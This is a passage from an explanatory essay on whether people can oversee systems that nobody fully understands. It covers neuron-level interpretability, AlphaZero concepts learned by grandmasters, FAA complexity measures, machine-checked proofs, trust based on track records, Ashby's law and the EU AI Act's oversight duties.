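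They then had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could tell a passage that strongly activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

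In November, Anthropic revisited the question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In a version of the open model Llama 3.1, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job when judged by its output, even though its inputs are unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

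Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which showed that facts are spread across neurons. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

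Researchers used a method called the *J-lens* to turn neurons' outputs into readable concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy measurements distort some of its readings, and they describe an improved version. A neuron's apparent meaning therefore depends partly on the method used to read it, and on whether researchers look at its inputs or its outputs.

### How many neurons a person would have to read

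Even if every neuron has a short description, a person may have too many descriptions to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of standard models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

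If each neuron's description had ten words, the 286,000 descriptions for one token would fill nearly thirty books of 100,000 words. Many of the same neurons would be active for the next token, so a reader wouldn't have to start over for each one. Still, a larger model can be much harder for a person to follow than a smaller one, even if its neurons are just as clear.

*Media Monitor* also reports two criticisms of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed unit for such a percentage, but it illustrates the difference between labelling neurons and explaining how they work together.

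Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The stated reasons mostly concern urgent problems with current models, so the shift is only weak evidence that a full explanation is out of reach.

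### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

The neuron studies changed the description of a network. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to change the observer, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It plays better than any human, so its network may represent ideas that human players don't have.

In any position, AlphaZero compares several possible continuations of the game. The researchers searched its activations for combinations that were stronger in the continuation it preferred than in worse ones, and treated each combination as a possible concept. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that were already well represented in human games.

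Four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the test. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in other examples, and finally tried a new set of positions. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

AlphaZero's network stayed the same, so the players' improvement suggests that some of the network's opacity came from what they hadn't yet learned. They learned the concepts from examples, without verbal definitions, much as players learn ordinary chess patterns. But with no control group and only four players solving a few dozen positions, the experiment can't rule out that the last set was easier or that practice alone helped. The filter also removed concepts that the student program couldn't learn, so the experiment didn't test whether people could learn them.

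### Must a short description exist?

AlphaZero almost certainly has a short, exact description. The rules of chess, the training program and a record of the program's random choices determine every weight. If a pseudorandom generator made those choices, its seed could replace the record. But a player who reads this description still won't know why AlphaZero moved its bishop. In the terms used for strings, the network has low Kolmogorov complexity and great logical depth. The same kind of description for a language model would have to include the training text, which can run to trillions of tokens.

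To understand a neural network, people need a description that they can use to predict and explain its behaviour. One reason to expect that such a description exists is that a network can't do well on new inputs unless it has found regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found one for a small network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its weights looked like a jumble until they discovered that the network turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations, so that totals wrapped around at 113 as hours on a clock do at twelve.

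A counting argument, however, supports the intrinsic view. Suppose a network can correctly give the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is seven random digits. Each number carries about 23 bits, so the whole list carries about 23 million. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page has room for about 5 million bits, so no book of that length can hold enough information to predict all the answers. This limit applies to every reader who doesn't already know the numbers, however intelligent.

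Yet "it looks up the name and gives the stored number" is a short description that covers the method and leaves out the data, and it may be all someone needs to know. Whether a similar description would work for a whole language model depends on how much of the model resembles the phone list and how much resembles the rotations, and nobody knows the proportions.

Some computations may also have no useful summary even though their rules are short. Creel quotes Humphreys on processes in which many parts act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Rule 30, the cellular automaton whose results language models failed to predict, may be an example, because nobody knows a general way to calculate a later row without calculating the rows in between. If parts of a network work like this, a person could know exactly what each neuron does and still have to run the network to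 find out its output.

How much a person has to read also depends on the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that the largest Gemma 3 model needs to keep its predictions nearly unchanged on all kinds of text. Someone who only wants to know why a model wrote "are" instead of "is" might need just ten minutes to read the descriptions of all the neurons involved.

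## How can a system be overseen when nobody understands all of it?

Someone who approves an airliner or an AI system has to consider more than one narrow question, because they are responsible for everything it might do. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet airliners are very safe, so good oversight can't require one person to understand the whole system. Overseers can allocate reviewers' time, have a machine prove that the system has certain properties, look for a simpler description, or rely on tools and reviewers with a good record. People still have to understand something with each method, but what they have to understand differs.

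### Counting what reviewers have to check

In 2014 the FAA commissioned the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to find out how complex an aircraft's electronics could become before nobody could assure their safety. The researchers first tried measuring the system's size, for example in lines of code, but found no clear link to safety. Their report, *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017), measures the *safety case* instead of the hardware or software. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims about the parts, which rest on evidence such as test results.

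When a component fails, the error can spread to other components, and the safety case needs an argument that each such spread is harmless. The researchers therefore counted the ways in which errors can spread, and called the total *error propagation complexity*:

EPC = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Fᵢⱼₖ × Oᵢⱼₖ.

Here i runs over the system's modes, such as takeoff and landing, j over its components, and k over each component's propagation points. These points are the outputs through which a component's failures can reach other components. F is the number of different failures that can leave through a point, and O is the *fan-out*, the number of components those failures can reach.

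Suppose three sensors each have one output, which feeds the same three displays. A sensor can fail in two ways, by sending nothing or by sending a wrong reading. The aircraft uses the sensors in two modes, and the displays pass nothing on, so they add nothing to the count. The complexity is

2 modes × 3 components × 1 point × 2 failures × fan-out of 3 = 36.

A fourth display would raise it to 48. For comparison, the researchers' model of a wheel-brake system had 20 components and scored 34 in one mode.

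To turn the count into a limit, Sheard and colleagues had to estimate how long people take to review each argument. One of them timed four reviews of safety cases for a small motor controller, which took about half a minute per propagation. Typical code inspection speeds suggested 1.3 minutes. The researchers then considered a hypothetical avionics system with 140 subsystems and, allowing for the number of hazards reviewers would have to consider, estimated that every 1,000 propagations would take 2.4 to 7.8 staff-years to review.

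For the budget, they used the Boeing 787, on which the FAA had spent about 100 staff-years. They assumed that half of this went to avionics, which is equivalent to about six people working for eight years. The limits are then

50 / 7.8 × 1,000 ≈ 6,400 and 50 / 2.4 × 1,000 ≈ 21,000.

With this team, the researchers would consider a system assurable below 6,400, borderline between 6,400 and 21,000, and too complex to assure above 21,000.

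They warn that they guessed the conversion factors because no data existed, and that readers should treat the boundary very cautiously. Another reason for caution is that the 5,110 propagations in the imagined system appear to cover only one mode, while the review time covers two. If so, both limits should be about twice as high.

The count can also miss much of what makes a review hard. A redesign of the motor controller removed a troublesome kind of failure, but the score fell only from 17 to 16. The researchers judged that the original needed two to three times as much effort to review as the redesign, and even in their own timings it took about 50% longer. In a Software Engineering Institute podcast, Sarah Sheard said that you can't really have a measure of complexity, because measurement is simplification.

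Like NASA's team, the researchers define complexity by difficulty, in their case difficulty for "humans, supplemented by tools". Their formula has no term for people, so once engineers have agreed on a design and a list of possible failures, anyone who applies it should get the same count. But the limit on how many propagations can be reviewed depends on the reviewers, and a team twice as large could handle twice as many. Sheard and colleagues also say that a system may be too complex to review from a stack of loose evidence but easy to review from an organised safety case. In *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance*, Sheard (2017) also asks how large a "discount" familiar components should get.

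Under this method, a reviewer needs to understand only one propagation at a time, but someone has to judge whether the list of failures is complete. The formula leaves out security attacks and accidents in which every component works properly but the combination is dangerous. Small doubts also add up. If each of 6,400 arguments has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

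1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 47%.

Most such mistakes might be harmless, but nobody can tell this by looking at the arguments separately.

### What "complex" means in aviation today

The study is not FAA policy. The agency's current guidance for large aeroplanes, issued in August 2024, defines complexity only by what is difficult to comprehend without analytical methods, and sets no numerical limit.

The FAA also defines a *conventional* system as one whose functions, technology and intended use closely resemble those of approved systems in common use. Whether a system is conventional depends on history as well as design, so an aircraft computer that is unconventional as the first of its type may be conventional twenty years later with the same design.

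For highly integrated systems, the guidance supplements tests and failure calculations with *development assurance*. Manufacturers plan and document their work so they can show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. A reviewer can then check how people built the system as well as the system itself. The process takes a lot of work, and *Small Airplane Considerations* (2013) argues that it may needlessly burden makers of small aeroplanes, whose systems are mostly simple and easy to understand.

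Reviewers must also consider combinations of failures. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022) describes a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that took off in 1991 with an undetected fault in a valve for a thrust reverser, the device that helps a jet slow down after landing. A short circuit combined with this fault to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The agency proposed requiring manufacturers to limit the risk from such pairs of failures, and its final rule (FAA, 2024) took effect that September. Considering pairs takes much more work, since the 36 propagations in the sensor example form 630 pairs.

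### Proving that a program has a property

Computers can do much of the checking if someone states precisely what a program must do. A *formal proof* shows that a statement is true for every permitted input, not just for the particular inputs tried in a test.

Suppose a shop takes $10 off a price p and then adds 20% tax, so the customer pays (p − 10) × 1.2. The shop wants to be sure the total is never negative. If p is at least 10, then p − 10 is at least zero, and multiplying it by 1.2 can't make it negative. This one-line proof covers every price from $10 up, which no number of tests could do.

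But if the shop sells something for $5, the formula gives −$6, and the shop pays the customer. The proof is correct, but its condition excludes this case, so someone has to know that the shop sells cheap items to catch the problem. The tax should also have come before the discount, but the proof can't reveal this error because nobody included the order in the statement to be proved.

Long proofs are hard for people to check, so engineers use programs called *proof assistants*, such as Lean and Rocq, which check every step against a small set of logical rules. Someone who trusts the proof assistant can accept a proof without reading it.

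In the past, people had to do most of the work of writing these proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the verification company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

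*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that run to 180 million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours every working day would need about 25 years to finish them, so the proofs are useful only because nobody has to read them all.

All the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that a program started at any of 239 entry points with an input smaller than 64 megabytes will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

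This rules out an important class of security flaws, but a program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy the specification. The guarantee is also limited to a model of one type of processor and operating system, so someone has to judge whether the real machine behaves like the model. The seL4 project warns users that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

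In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) ask how much assurance such proofs give users of the software. That depends partly on other software that the proof assumes is correct. For example, one tester who fuzzed a verified compression program found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which runs programs written in Lean.

Specifications are usually much easier to read than programs, but there could still be too many for people to read. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes writing a rule that generates the specifications. If an AI tool translates programs from one language to another, for example, a single rule can require each new program to give the same result as the old one for every input. People check this rule once, however many programs the tool translates. But a mistake in the rule affects every specification it generates. The rule also preserves mistakes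 in the old programs, so a program that applied tax in the wrong order would still do so after a perfect translation.

This approach works best when someone can state what counts as a correct result, and people often use neural networks because nobody can. Engineers can prove that a program sorts a list correctly, but they have no complete specification of a helpful answer or of a picture that contains a cat. They can still prove narrower properties, such as that a model's code never sends data to an outside address, but they need other methods for the rest.

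### A machine's proof and simpler ones

Sometimes a machine establishes a result and people try to understand it afterwards. This happened with the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which every condition offers three options and a solution must satisfy at least one option in each condition. For example, a party's guest list might have to meet the condition "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cat comes", along with hundreds of others about the same guests.

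With n guests there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. Better methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis was that, for some constant δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles, which is still exponential in n.

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, among many others). There is a method whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. If it took 2^√n steps, a figure chosen only for illustration, 10,000 guests would require 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas a method taking 2^(δn) steps with δ at one tenth would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

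OpenAI's proof came with a version that Lean had checked, but *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check what the formal statement means. If the definition of a method had accidentally allowed a ready-made table of answers for each number of guests, the theorem would have been easy to prove and of little interest, but Lean would still have accepted it.

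Besides checking the statement, researchers looked for simpler proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that they posted some within days. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to another. These proofs made the same theorem easier for people to follow.

The case also shows how easily people can mistake their own ignorance for a property of the problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a well-supported guess that no one could do much better than the known methods, whereas the lower bound for sorting cards is a theorem.

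A proof that a computer can check can be hard for a person to understand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days turning the theorem's proof into 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. The Lean version is longer partly because it has to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite. Experts needed months to verify Wiles's proof, whereas a computer can check the Lean version mechanically. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true will learn more from Wiles's proof.

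In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

Their statement is about mathematics, and an overseer may not need this kind of understanding. Someone whose work assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis can stop relying on it once they know it is false. But to tell whether the same idea threatens another assumption, they have to understand how the proof works. Similarly, a machine-checked proof can be enough for an inspector who approves one version of a program, but the engineers who will change the program need to know which parts of it the proof depends on.

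A team that waits for somebody to simplify a system before approving it may wait a long time, because nobody can count on finding a simpler description. For example, the four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand arrangements. In 1997 four other mathematicians reduced the number to 633, but they still relied on a computer to do the checking.

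### Trusting a good record

If no simple description is available, people can rely on whatever has worked before. Most people trust their eyes without knowing how the retina works. In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory of knowledge called *reliabilism* on such cases. Under reliabilism, roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain it.

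Durán and Formanek, the philosophers who proposed the test of opacity based on checking by hand, applied this idea to computer simulations. They argued that scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation they can't follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable. The evidence can come from tests against known results, checks on whether its answers hold under small changes in the assumptions, its past successes and failures, and expert judgment. On this account, an overseer has to understand the evidence about the system but not the system's internal steps.

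How much a record proves depends on how rare the failures have to be. If a system has worked n times without failing, and the uses are independent and alike, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3 / n.

If a system has been used n times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate r is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for small r. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which may be good enough for a spelling checker.

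The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers usually take this to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. An airline with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to operate for about 1,000 years without such a failure to show from experience alone that its aircraft meet this standard. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued on similar grounds that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

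A record also has to cover the right kind of work. Suppose an AI reviewer has caught 99% of the errors in short changes to web pages, and a team now wants it to review a long change to payment software. The record is excellent if the relevant process is "reviewing code", but there is no record for "reviewing long changes to payment software". Philosophers call the problem of choosing how broadly to describe the process the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to solve it. Engineers can test the reviewer on payment software first, but they need some understanding of the reviewer to know which differences between the tasks matter.

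Scientists rely on colleagues' work that they can't check themselves, but they expect those colleagues to be able to answer for it. Inkeri Koskinen objects that nobody can take that role for a neural network's results if nobody understands what the network has learned. A company can still promise to pay for any damage, which gives it a reason to be careful, but that promise doesn't help an investigator find out what went wrong.

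Teams increasingly have AI review code that AI also wrote, and the record of one reviewer says little about how well several will work together. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and have the same blind spots, they miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar data, may come close to this. An overseer can find out by planting known errors in code and counting how many get past both reviewers. The overseer doesn't need to know how the reviewers work, but the planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. Even a perfect AI reviewer would still leave the team with comprehension debt.

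The tools people use to manage complexity become part of what they oversee. Sheard notes in the slides that people have to trust these tools, and that the tools add complexity of their own. The slides also quote a 2000 warning by Noyes and colleagues that layers of automation had gradually cut pilots off from the reality of flying.

### Having enough responses

An overseer must be able to act on problems as well as notice them. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* sets a lower limit on how many different responses this takes.

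Suppose a reservoir rises by 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres overnight, depending on the rain. The keeper wants the same water level every morning but has a gate with only two settings, which lower the water by 0 or 2 metres. After the keeper has chosen the best setting for each night, the final change is as follows:

| Rise from rain | Best gate setting | Final change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 m | 0 m | +1 m |
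| 2 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| 3 m | 2 m | +1 m |

Two different outcomes remain, and no cleverer choice of settings could reduce them to one. In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the number of outcomes is at least

D / R.

Here that is 4 / 2 = 2. A gate with four settings could keep the level constant.

The law also applies to people who oversee AI systems. Someone who can only approve or reject an AI system's recommendation has two responses, so they can't correct a hundred mistakes in a hundred different ways. An automatic tool can supply the missing responses, just as a motor could move a gate to many settings. The keeper then has to recognise when the motor has set the gate wrongly and know how to take over.

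A stop button can deal with any number of faults because stopping leads to the same outcome whatever the fault was. This doesn't break Ashby's law of requisite variety, which applies only when the same response to different faults leads to different outcomes. Stopping is usually acceptable for a chatbot but not for an aircraft's flight controls, so the crew needs other responses.

### What European law requires

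The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

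The Act also says overseers should remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

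None of this requires anyone to understand every part of a system. A recruiter can oversee a screening tool without knowing what any of its neurons do, but they need to know which kinds of applicants it tends to misjudge and have the authority to overrule it. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave much of the standard open to interpretation, so two companies could disagree about how much a recruiter must know.

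These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Aircraft remain mostly under separate aviation rules.
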